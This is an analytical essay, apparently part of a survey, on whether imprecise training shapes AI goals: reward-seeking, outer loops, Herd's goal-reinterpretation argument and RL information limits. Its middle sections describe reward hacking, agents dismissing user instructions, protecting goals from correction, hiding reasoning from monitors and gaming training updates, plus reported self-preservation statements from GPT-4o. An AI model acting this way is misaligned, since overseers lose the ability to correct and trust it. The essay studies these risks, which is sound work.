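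Paul Christiano, one of the developers of reinforcement learning from human feedback, disagreed in the comments. Christiano accepted that gradient descent won't find the best possible policy, and that people working on alignment might exploit this. But Christiano argued that if one policy has a lower loss than another, that is a strong reason to expect gradient descent to learn the one with the lower loss. A model with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to do better by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, because real reward signals never match the task perfectly. Christiano asked what specific failure of gradient descent would stop a model from learning to do this. If gradient descent could strengthen only what was already there, it would be surprising that GPT-3 ever came to deal with the meanings of words. Christiano also gave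 the evolutionary example little weight, since human brains do much besides learning from reward, and people do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren.

Turner answered that a lower loss is a reason why something should happen but doesn't explain how it happens. In supervised learning, each gradient points toward the desired output, but in reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from what it tries. A sufficiently reflective agent might avoid experiences that would change its aims. In Turner's example, an agent that likes raspberries avoids highly rewarded blueberries.

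A commenter pointed out that pursuing the task and pursuing the reward can earn a model the same rewards, just as reaching doors and reaching red things did in the maze. Something besides the rewards must therefore explain why one motive develops and not the other. This problem doesn't depend on any weakness in gradient descent.

The three positions imply different things about an imprecise outer optimiser. If Christiano is right, the imprecision offers a little protection, since it may stop a model from learning to aim at a flawed reward, and better training would remove that protection. If Turner is right, the model's aim depends on what it was processing when rewards arrived, so two runs with the same reward can produce models with different aims. The commenter's point implies that even a perfect optimiser could not determine whether a model aims at the task or the reward if doing the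 task and earning the reward always coincide in the training data. Developers would need data in which the two differ.

The disagreement between Christiano and Turner is partly about quantity. In a simple model of selection, training changes the odds between two dispositions according to

odds after = odds before × e^(reward gap × amount of training)

Suppose a model starts out 99 times as likely to do the task as to pursue reward. If pursuing reward earns 0.05 more per attempt, the two become equally likely after about 92 units of training. With a gap of 0.005 this takes about 919 units, and with no gap it never happens. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest where graders often make mistakes that a model can predict, and Turner's where such mistakes are rare. Actual training is messier, because it can't reinforce a disposition that never appears in an attempt.

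That last condition has become easier to meet. Turner has since conceded that language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can occur and be reinforced. Turner now thinks reward-pursuing models are more likely than the 2022 essay suggested, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously. None of the three positions supports the view that training errors are unimportant, because in each the aim still comes from training.

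### Slow outer loops that constrain fast ones

An outer optimiser can also be useful despite being weak. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes systems with a slow outer loop, which learns little from each trial but responds to real outcomes such as death or bankruptcy, and a fast inner loop, which learns efficiently but may be pursuing the wrong thing. Gwern illustrates the outer loop's inefficiency with a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The business gets one bit of information about perhaps billions of decisions, with no indication of which ones caused the failure.

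The outer loop is useful because the inner one can go wrong in ways that its own measures don't reveal. The AI company DeepMind trained agents to play capture the flag in teams. Within each match, the agents learned from points for actions such as taking flags, which gave them plenty of feedback. But an agent could collect points while its team lost. So a slower outer loop compared a population of 30 agents by who won, replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of the better ones, and adjusted how much each agent valued the various points. Gwern argues that without this loop, the agents might have settled into greedy tactics that win skirmishes but lose matches.

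This gives some support to the claim that imprecise training is harmless. Evolution and bankruptcy are much cruder than gradient descent, yet over time they can keep far more sophisticated processes aligned with results. An outer loop can work even if it learns little from each trial, as long as its errors aren't all in the same direction.

But it has to meet three other conditions, which Gwern takes from the theory of natural selection: successful systems must be copied faithfully, the copies must vary, and selection must depend on the traits that matter. Corporations vary and go bankrupt, but they can't copy themselves, and Gwern thinks this is why they haven't evolved to be hugely more efficient. In AI training, developers can copy weights exactly and get variation by sampling many attempts.

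Training can select a repair that passes its tests but doesn't work, whereas a bankrupt company really has run out of money. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training with two graders, one of which agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time and the other 92%. The model trained with the weaker grader peaked after 200 steps, while the other was still improving when training ended. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small network learned from a grader that accepted some wrong answers. The proportion of accepted answers kept rising even after the proportion of correct ones began to fall. The information available during training could not distinguish correct answers from accepted mistakes, so training for longer would not have exposed the problem.

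An outer loop also has to act before the inner one does too much damage. Gwern notes that a large failing company can take decades to die. Similarly, if the invoicing program sends out wrong bills for six months, customers will eventually complain and developers may use the complaints to train a later version of the model, but the wrong bills will already have gone out. The outer loop won't respond at all to harm that nobody traces back to the model.

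### Whether a good reasoner can correct its own training

The best objection to all this is that a good reasoner can revise its first judgement of a plan. It can check whether its score has left something out, look for evidence against its favourite repair, and allow for mistakes it tends to make. In the selection example the score was fixed before the search began, but a real model can improve its score during the search.

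This is right for many errors. If the searcher judges each of its 1,000 candidates ten times and averages the results, and the errors are independent each time, the average true value of its choice rises from 2.90 to 3.20, close to the 3.24 it would get with a perfect score. If half the variance of the error recurs in every judgement, repetition cannot raise that value above about 3.06. If the model ignores a harm every time, repeating the judgement does not help.

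However, a capable model can gather new evidence by running the repaired program on invoices that no test covers, opening the saved files or asking the user. This evidence can expose mistakes that its training never penalised. The model also learned a great deal from ordinary text before any grader scored it, including what people who ask for a repair usually want. Its understanding of the user therefore doesn't have to share the grader's mistakes, which makes the objection a strong one against the examples with simple agents and small networks.

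A model that can correct its score still needs a basis for the correction. A method proposed by Yano and colleagues is a good test case. It statistically divides many answers into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring one, and uses the difference to estimate when further search would start to do harm. Nobody has to mark the answers, but the method assumes that the group with the higher average contains the correct ones. If training has left the model giving higher scores to wrong answers on average, the method will still produce an estimate, but it will be misleading.

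Knowing about a mistake is also different from acting on it. Gwern describes a long effort to build gloves and socks that would warn people who cannot feel pain, for example because of leprosy, when they were about to injure themselves. The patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. After the designers added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. They had the information, and presumably they did not want to be injured, but the warning didn't count for enough at the moment of choice. (People and language models differ in many ways, so this shows only that the two things can come apart.)

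The objection therefore depends on much the same condition as the modest claim about following the prompt. Training must have taught the model to look for evidence that the user would object, and to drop a plan when it finds some. A model that gives too little weight to the user's objection can discover that its repair changed the file format, accurately note this in its reasoning, and submit the repair anyway.

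## The view that reasoning can revise the goals training gave it

People who stress reasoning and people who stress training disagree about where a model's goal comes from, but both usually treat it as fixed while the model works. On a third view, a model that reasons well enough may also reason about what its goal is, in which case neither the training objective nor the goal in the prompt reliably determines what it ends up pursuing.

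Seth Herd's *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) makes a detailed case that reasoning can revise the goals training gave a model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work. Herd researched psychology and neuroscience before turning to AI alignment.

### From subgoals to the top goal

Herd imagines a near-future agent called SuperClaude that works about as well as a smart, focused person, has some long-term memory, and starts out helpful, honest and harmless. Herd also assumes that training left no hidden optimiser in the agent's weights, so any trouble has to come from its reasoning.

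The argument starts with an ordinary skill that long tasks require, which is remembering what each part is for. Suppose a user asks an agent whether a product is any good. The agent separates the real reviews from the fake ones, asks itself why it was doing that, and remembers the user's question. Usually it then answers. But it could repeat the step and ask why it was pursuing the user's goal. Training rewarded it for tracing subgoals back to the goals they serve, and only another learned tendency makes it stop when it reaches the user's request.

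The agent also has a reason to keep clarifying its goal, since misunderstanding a goal makes it harder to achieve. Questioning a goal in order to replace it doesn't help achieve it, because an agent sent for coffee won't fetch any if it decides to do something else. Herd argues that a model's top goal will always need some clarifying, because it exists only as a vague pattern spread across the weights.

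An agent may clarify a goal by considering situations it has never met. People do this on a small scale when someone asks them for five dollars and they wonder what they would do if asked a hundred more times. A model might ask what its goals would imply if it ran the world. Training never covered that case, so the answer depends on how its training generalises. An agent trained only on red doors faces the same problem when it meets a blue one, except that here the model only imagines the new situation.

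SuperClaude may then settle on a new interpretation of its goals. It might conclude that it should be helpful exactly as its developers intended. It might also decide that "following instructions" only meant acting on earlier text in its context, which it could write itself. It might decide that preventing harm matters most and requires forcing people to be safe. Or it might notice that a script keeps inserting the user's goal into its context, and dismiss the reminders as interference.

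Memory could make such a conclusion last. In the schematic, the conclusion becomes part of the context c and changes how the model scores plans without changing the weights θ. An agent whose goals compete for its effort also has a reason to rank them and protect the most important from later change. Herd once hoped this would lock in good goals, but now thinks an agent would first want to be sure which goals were most important, which would start the risky inspection.

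### Why training on tasks may not prevent it

Reinforcement learning should discourage all this, because an agent that drops the user's goal halfway through usually fails the task. Herd replies that the pressure weakens as it succeeds. The policy gradient shows why. If a model revises its goal with probability p, the average push against doing so (measured on the logarithm of the odds) is proportional to

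p(1 − p) × reward lost by revising

Training therefore does little to correct rare behaviour. If revising its goal lowers the model's reward by one unit, reducing the probability of revision, p, from 10% to 1% takes about 95 units of training, and reducing it from 1% to 0.1% takes about 905. At 0.1%, a model that did a million tasks a day would still revise its goal in about a thousand of them. Herd expects ordinary training to leave this behaviour barely suppressed, so a situation that prompts more reflection than training did could bring it back.

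The calculation treats goal revision as a separate behaviour, so it could understate the effect of training. A model that has earned millions of rewards for doing what users ask may have learned a general habit that also discourages revision. Developers could also provoke reasoning about top goals during training and penalise the bad conclusions. Herd thinks this might work but doubts that anyone will do it thoroughly. The model still has to reason carefully about subgoals and about what users mean, and it is hard to train away reasoning about top goals while keeping those other kinds.

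### Herd's reasons for hope and the objections

Herd is uncertain and gives several reasons why things might go well. One is that a model that starts out nice may choose nice goals, as kind ten-year-olds mostly grow into kind adults. Herd gives this limited weight because people have brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward that keep working while they reason, and language models have no equivalent.

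SuperClaude might also conclude that it has no top goal and doesn't need one. Herd finds this plausible but unstable, since some later task may go better if the agent makes its current goal permanent. Developers can also read the model's reasoning and have a second model review its plans. These checks take few resources and catch ordinary mistakes, so developers may well adopt them, although a capable model could learn to hide its reasoning. All these protections might only need to last until the model has helped align its successors.

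One commenter objected that reasoning about a goal is different from changing it. People can ask whether they want to get thirsty, but they can't decide not to. A language model that came to dislike predicting tokens would still have to produce the next one. Following instructions is less deeply built in than predicting tokens, but developers have used an enormous amount of computing power to train models to do it. The commenter could imagine models misreading instructions or learning a poor substitute for following them, but not reasoning their way out of following them altogether.

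Herd answered with the example of hunger strikers, who still feel hungry but act on a goal they have adopted, sometimes until they die. This is a good reply to the claim that deep drives always override other goals. However, hunger strikers usually act on convictions they already had, so they are a better example of reordering existing goals than of inventing new ones. Herd partly accepted the commenter's point and in many places changed the essay's wording from "changing" goals to "re-interpreting" them.

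Another commenter saw little evidence for a sudden "phase shift" as models grow, and expected alignment to look much as it does now, with better behaviour on average and more alarming exceptions. Herd replied that the phrase referred to an agent fixing its own goals, not to a jump in ability, and that the argument is about what happens after a model reaches SuperClaude's level.

A third commenter wondered whether a model might have something like an epiphany as its context changed, without deliberately ranking its goals. The commenter suggested giving a model slightly contradictory goals and seeing whether it settles on one over a very long context. This test would also show how the model came to prefer that goal, which the outcome alone can't show.

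### What researchers have tested

The first experiments on this subject used models that are now out of date. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, start from the idea that a good planner knows when to "step back", which means dropping its current approach if planning again from a higher goal, with everything it now knows, would lead it to do something different. A model that applied this rule at every level would eventually apply it to its top goal. If the model would reject that goal after examining it, then it had behaved well only because it had never done so, and getting better at planning would make it misaligned.

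To test stepping back, the researchers told GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations by factoring and to switch to the standard formula if necessary. They interrupted the solutions at intervals and asked whether a different approach would be better. GPT-4 answered yes more often shortly before it switched, but GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. The evidence is fairly weak because different wordings of the question gave conflicting results, and the researchers picked one arbitrarily. They also meant to use only equations that don't factor, but both solutions they print are for equations that do, such as x² − 16x + 39 = 0.

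In another experiment, Lucassen and colleagues asked the models to choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion, looking for cycles in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 had fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed out a cycle, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, under all six wordings of the question, unlike GPT-3.5-turbo. This suggests that the more capable model was more likely to revise inconsistent preferences. But for a player who wants to win, a cycle among cards is a mistake, and correcting it doesn't change the goal of winning. Herd also points out that the study did not directly examine reasoning about top goals.

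Herd's own observations are anecdotes. In some long conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and to want to survive, usually after users had asked it about itself. Herd also led Claude Opus 4.1 through one long discussion of its goals, in which it raised the idea of stopping its future self from reinterpreting those goals. It did so partly on its own, but it needed a lot of prodding.

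Newer experiments show that context can change what models say and choose. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after various activities. After ten rounds of debate with another model about safety and moral dilemmas, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and 40.6% of its choices of action. After doing its own research on political topics, it changed only 1.7% of its stated positions and 9.9% of its choices. Debate can therefore change a model's stated positions and choices substantially without changing its weights. The questions differed between the two activities, so these figures don't prove that debate has more influence than research.

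Conversations about the model itself may weaken the effect of its training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in a model's internal activity that separates the trained Assistant character from other characters the model can play. In simulated conversations, three models stayed close to the Assistant when discussing coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Demands that the model reflect on its own workings were among the messages that moved it away. The further a model had moved, the more often it went along with a harmful request that followed.

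This supports Herd's claim that reflection can take a model into territory that its training covers poorly. In these conversations, however, the simulated user pushed the model there. Herd's scenario also needs a lasting change, but the model's position depended mainly on the latest message and much less on its earlier position, so returning to the invoicing program would probably bring the Assistant back.

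Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, came closer to letting models work out their aims on their own. Six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt, tested its drafts in trial conversations, and could declare itself finished. In some of the 54 runs the model had no assigned goal, and in others its goal was to make itself happier or better.

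Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model, usually from the first draft on. A search of the 134 prompts written without an assigned goal found no vocabulary of domination, deception or power-seeking. The instruction to seek happiness had more effect than repeated revision. On average, 99% of the prompts in a run mentioned the user when the task was improvement, compared with 31% when it was happiness.

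This is mildly reassuring about what models say they value, but Stroganov did not measure whether they acted on those values. One GPT-4o run kept the usual values through 101 rounds of revision. A judge compared GPT-4o's answers before and after 20 of its revisions, without knowing which were which, and could not reliably prefer either version for any of them. The run therefore shows that the values persisted through about a hundred changes of wording, but not that they would persist through serious attempts to revise them.

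None of these experiments had a model think at length about its own top goal, without an opponent, and then checked its behaviour on unrelated work. Herd proposes a similar experiment, in which a second model would add Socratic questions to the first model's reasoning to imitate the deeper reflection of future models.

### Raspberries and blueberries

A reasoner might also influence its goals while it is being trained, because in reinforcement learning it learns only from the actions it tries. Turner's raspberry and blueberry example, from the exchange with Christiano, shows how this could work.

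The agent has earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry and now likes raspberries. A new maze contains a blueberry worth 100. The agent understands that if it eats the blueberry, training will make it seek blueberries and it will collect fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze. Under the formula for rare behaviour, the average push toward the blueberry is proportional to p(1 − p) × 99, where p is the probability that the agent eats it. If p is zero, the push is zero, however large the reward.

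Another commenter found this combination of abilities bizarre. They argued that an agent that can foresee the update must also be able to foresee the reward of 100, and that a sensible planner would take it. The commenter was confident that EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model of its environment, would choose the blueberry. Turner replied that people knew that vices were self-reinforcing long before they knew anything about the brain's reward circuits, and that some avoided vices for that reason.

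The commenter is right about EfficientZero, because it ranks plans by the reward it predicts. But an agent that ranks plans by how many raspberries they yield could predict a reward of 100 and still not aim for it. The reply therefore assumes that the agent's reasoning aims at reward, which is the point in dispute. Turner's example also assumes an agent that already cares about raspberries in its distant future, not just the next one.

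Such an agent would also need to avoid the blueberry almost every time. Suppose it enters the maze by accident once in 1,000 attempts. If developers train it with DeepSeek's method on 100,000 questions, with 16 attempts at each, it will eat about 1,600 blueberries. When only one of the 16 attempts at a question finds the blueberry, that attempt gets an advantage of about +3.9, so training reinforces it strongly. Developers can also train the agent on examples of blueberry-eating that someone else supplies, and Turner accepts that an agent forced into such experiences would change. A model that reasons therefore has the most power over its training when developers train it only on its own attempts and it almost never makes a mistake in avoiding the reward.

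Models can already state preferences about being modified. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) found that those preferences depend partly on how a model has learned to describe itself.

### Whether training still sets the goals

Training still shapes any revision a model makes to its goals. The weights influence whether the model examines what its goal is for, which imagined cases it gives weight to, which arguments it accepts, and when it stops reasoning about the question. Even the raspberry agent protects a taste that earlier training gave it.

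Models also learn the habit of reflection in training. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that models begin to develop self-reflection while learning to predict text, before any reinforcement learning, though it studied models checking their answers, not their goals. In Stroganov's experiment, the two Claude models rejected about 70% of their own drafts and declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs. GPT-4o rejected under 4% of its drafts and declared itself finished in one of its nine runs. The choice of model made more difference than the assigned goal, as one would expect if models learn how to reflect during training, though hidden instructions from the companies that run them could also contribute.

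Training may also limit how much a model's new conclusions affect what it does. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o often brought up values such as power and achievement in its reasoning without acting on them in its reply, while security and concern for others more often carried over into the reply. The paper suggests that later training may cause this difference. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* discusses the related view that a model with no human partner settles into the character that training reinforced most.

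So Herd's argument doesn't refute the claim that training sets a model's goals, if that means training determines how the model responds to each possible line of thought. But it counts against the stronger claim that developers can infer a model's lasting goals from the training objective or from its behaviour before it reflects. Two copies of SuperClaude with identical weights could meet different users, write different notes to themselves and end up interpreting "helpful" differently.

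How much this matters depends on how far such copies would diverge. Stroganov offers a rough first measure, the overlap between the values named in different final prompts, where 1 means identical sets and 0 means no shared values. The overlap averaged 0.59 between runs of the same model and 0.48 between runs of different models. Training therefore had a detectable but fairly small effect, partly because all six models already had so much in common.

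The argument does little to show that good reasoning makes imprecise training harmless. To correct a bad goal, a model needs the same trained concern for users' objections that it needs to correct a bad plan. Without that concern, reflection could lead the model to explain away a good goal. Testing before release would catch this only if the tests gave the model time, memory and reasons to think about what it was doing.

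## Whether the reasoning is the stronger optimiser

People who think imprecise training doesn't matter and people who worry about it often agree that a capable model's reasoning is a stronger optimiser than the gradient descent that set its weights. Whether they are right depends on the stage of training, because learning to predict text gives a model an enormous amount of information, while reinforcement learning gives it very little per attempt.

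### A layer that performs gradient descent

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) provides the most literal case of an optimiser inside a trained network. It showed in a small experiment that a single layer of a simplified transformer can carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in its input.

The network sees N pairs of inputs and outputs, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), which all follow the same hidden linear rule. It then sees a new input x and has to predict the output. An ordinary program could start with a linear model whose weights W are all zero and take one step of gradient descent on the squared error. The step, and the prediction that follows from it, are

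ΔW = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀ

prediction = ΔW x = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where η is the learning rate and xᵢ · x measures how well an example's input matches the new one.

A self-attention layer does much the same calculation. It compares the current item with each earlier item, then adds up the contents of the earlier items in proportion to how well they match. If the layer matches on the inputs, adds up the outputs and multiplies by η/N, its result is exactly the prediction above. The layer's own weights stay fixed throughout. (This holds for linear attention, which leaves out the softmax function that standard transformers use to turn matches into proportions.)

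Suppose the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and η is 0.4. Then ΔW is 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2, and the layer correctly predicts 6 for an input of 3. If the examples are 1 → 2 and 3 → 6 instead, ΔW is 4, and the same layer overshoots, predicting 12 for an input of 3. A single step at a fixed rate can't be right for every set of examples, so training finds the rate that works best on average.

When von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer from scratch on random regression problems, it learned this method. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step, and its errors grew in the same way on inputs larger than any in training. Its weights also matched the ones they had worked out by hand, after a correction for scale. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a faster variant that also transforms the inputs at each layer. Networks with softmax matched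 less closely. In later work, von Oswald and colleagues found a similar mechanism in transformers trained only to predict the next element of synthetic sequences, so it can develop without training on regression problems.

### From regression to language models

Critics doubt that this explains much about large language models. When a prompt lists a few countries with their capitals and then names Germany, the model has already learned that Berlin is the capital, and the examples only indicate that the task is to name it. The regression network has to infer the rule from its examples, and it was trained only on such problems.

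Another criticism is that the layer performs the gradient step only for squared error. It has no separate, replaceable objective, so it arguably fails the 2019 definition of an optimiser, which requires an explicitly represented objective. It also doesn't take the consequences of its outputs into account. Defenders reply that gradient descent doesn't either, yet everyone calls it an optimiser.

The fixed loss matters more to this dispute than the name does. The context supplied the examples, but training had already set the loss the layer minimises and the size of its step. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can produce an inner optimiser, but it gives no evidence that such an optimiser is free of the objective training gave it. It is unclear how far this applies to a model comparing repairs in written text, since minimising squared error is very different from preferring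 one patch to another.

Newer work suggests that in-context learning covers several methods, and that the training data determine which one a network learns. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. With few chains, the network learned to recognise which chain it was seeing and recall that chain's probabilities from its weights, but it failed on new chains. With many chains, it learned to find earlier occurrences of the current state and count what had followed them, which works for any chain. With a number in between, the network learned the general method first, but further outer optimisation replaced it with memorised chains and made the network worse at learning from new material.

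Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) directly compared the two kinds of learning in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They invented a task in which Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, had to sort pairs of whole numbers under 100 into two classes with meaningless names, "Baz" and "Rud". A straight line through the grid of pairs separated the classes. Either the model saw labelled pairs in its prompt, or gradient descent adjusted its weights using the same pairs.

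Learning from the prompt and gradient descent reached similar accuracy at similar speed, but with different mistakes. When learning from the prompt, the model favoured rules it knew from pretraining, such as labelling pairs by which number is larger. If the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, it ignored the numbers and gave every new pair the same label. Gradient descent produced weaker biases of this kind, but it also suppressed information about the numbers that the task didn't need. Neither method was clearly the stronger one in this test, though the model had to answer with a single token and so couldn't use written reasoning to notice its mistakes.

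### How much each attempt teaches

Information gives a better comparison than the number of learning steps, which served for evolution and the brain. The information in a pass/fail reward depends on how predictable the result is. If an attempt passes with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when half the attempts pass, 0.47 when a tenth pass and 0.08 when a hundredth pass.

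A policy gradient multiplies the direction that would make an attempt more probable by the attempt's advantage. The model could compute that direction without a grader, so, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains, the weight update can't contain more information about the reward than the advantage does. This limit may not apply to other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as algorithms that also learn to predict what they will observe.

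Thinking Machines, an AI company, trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. Each attempt gives at most one bit, so the total is at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. Those 5.3 million attempts gave at most 5.3 million bits, about two thirds of a megabyte. If only a tenth of the attempts had passed, the limit would have been about 2.5 million bits.

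This little information should fit into a small change to the model, as it did when Morris and colleagues trained only 13 parameters. Thinking Machines likewise found that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems worked as well when it trained only an add-on of about 3 million numbers as when it trained all 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a model gets far more information per token from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, than from reinforcement learning. Each token of text can teach a model up to about 16 bits at the very start of pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning to gain one bit, or a million tokens on a long agentic task.

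| Source of information | Rough amount |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on 10 trillion tokens, Ord's estimate for GPT-4 | 30 trillion bits |
| R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts | At most 5.3 million bits |
| 320,000 attempts at mathematics problems | At most 320,000 bits |
| 32,768 tokens of new text in one context | 33,000 to 98,000 bits |

*The last row assumes 1 to 3 bits per token, and a context of the length at which DeepSeek first cut off R1-Zero's attempts.*

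The claim that gradient descent is a weak optimiser is wrong about pretraining, which also uses gradient descent and gives a model most of its knowledge. The claim is much closer to the truth for reinforcement learning, because one long context can contain as much information as tens of thousands of graded attempts.

Suppose the repaired invoicing program fails a test. The reward carries at most one bit of information for training. The error message identifies the invoice and shows that the program printed 10.34 where the test expected 10.35. If the message is 50 tokens long, it carries perhaps 50 to 150 bits, and the agent can use them on its next try. Only text from outside the model counts toward this total, because the model's reasoning works over information it already has. The agent loses what it has learned when the context ends, unless it keeps notes, whereas training changes how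 the model behaves for every later user.

Ord accepts that bits also differ in value. The exact wording of a hasty forum comment is worth very little, while success or failure at a task is nearly always relevant to that task. A grader could also convey more than one bit by giving partial credit. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning will still produce deep abilities in the areas developers train on, but that the limited information it provides will result in a lack of breadth.

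*bits per sample*, a post by Dwarkesh Patel, adds that the information gained per unit of computing is the number of attempts that unit allows, multiplied by the information in each attempt. The post says both are usually low in reinforcement learning.

Yet reinforcement learning works well, sometimes producing large gains in as few as ten steps. A self-described speculative essay, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), explains this much as Morris and colleagues explained their own result. It argues that the few bits in a reward are nearly all signal, while most of the information in pretraining is irrelevant to any one task. The essay points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts supplies information on every token but works less well. On this account, a few relevant bits can move a strong model a short distance in the right direction,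 but they could never teach it language from scratch.

The essay assumes that the reward perfectly captures what the developers want. When it doesn't, precisely targeted training can also reinforce behaviour they don't want. For example, a grader that accepts the patch recognising the three test invoices gives a clear, well-targeted bit of feedback in favour of cheating.

### Written lessons against weight updates

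If text carries much more information than a score, a model might learn faster by writing down what went wrong than by having its weights changed. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a method that improves a system's prompts while the weights stay fixed.

GEPA runs a prompt on a few tasks and collects the model's reasoning, its score and any comments from the grader, such as compiler errors. A language model uses these to diagnose the failures and rewrite the prompt. If the new version scores better on those few tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool and tests it on more tasks. GEPA mostly builds on prompts that are the best so far on at least one task, even if they are mediocre overall. When the search always built on the prompt with the best average score, it tended to get stuck after an early success.

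Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used, on the open model Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 attempts per task.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
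| Checking claims against sources (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Delegating without leaking private details (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

*Scores in per cent. The attempt counts include a variant of GEPA that merges prompts.*

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks. It used most of its attempts to test candidate prompts and learned from only 79 to 737 of them. On one task, it matched GRPO's best validation score after learning from six attempts. Its lessons were also readable, and they transferred to another company's model. Prompts developed for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points.

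GRPO clearly beat GEPA only on competition mathematics, where it gained 10.7 points to GEPA's 4.7. This makes sense if the other tasks mainly required knowing what to do, which a paragraph of advice can convey, while hard mathematics required doing many steps reliably. The comparison also stopped at 24,000 attempts, and R1-Zero had over 200 times as many, so it shows which method learns faster from limited experience but not which would do better with many more attempts.

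However, GEPA is only partly a case of reasoning outperforming training. A model proposes each change by reasoning, but changes are selected by their score, so the score is still the objective of an outer loop. Agrawal and colleagues showed that the method depends little on what that objective is. They reversed it, using GEPA to search for additions to a prompt that would make a model fail without changing the task. GEPA found an instruction padded with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, which reduced GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began to give the placeholder for the answer instead of an answer.

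### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Another way to judge the strength of reinforcement learning is to test whether it gives a model new abilities. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

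Both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 45%. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the base model has about a 99% chance of solving either one, while the trained model still solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues also checked that the base models weren't just guessing. For 24 of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that one base model solved, at least one of its attempts used valid reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already has, while training it on a stronger model's answers can teach it new reasoning.

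Later experiments traced much of the change to a small share of tokens. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained a model with 4 billion weights by reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain alone.

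The hybrid also kept more of the base model's variety, solving 67.5% of the problems with 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. But those few tokens nearly doubled the length of the base model's answers. Simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce the benefit of the later substitutions. The trained model had learned where such choices help.

Researchers who think reinforcement learning can add abilities stress longer training and better-chosen tasks. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence for both sides. On 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, the base model could solve every one within 64 attempts. But when training continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30% to 41%. A survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), describes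 evidence that long training with periodic resets can find strategies absent from the base model. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves simple skills until the model can combine them into reasoning that the base model never produced.

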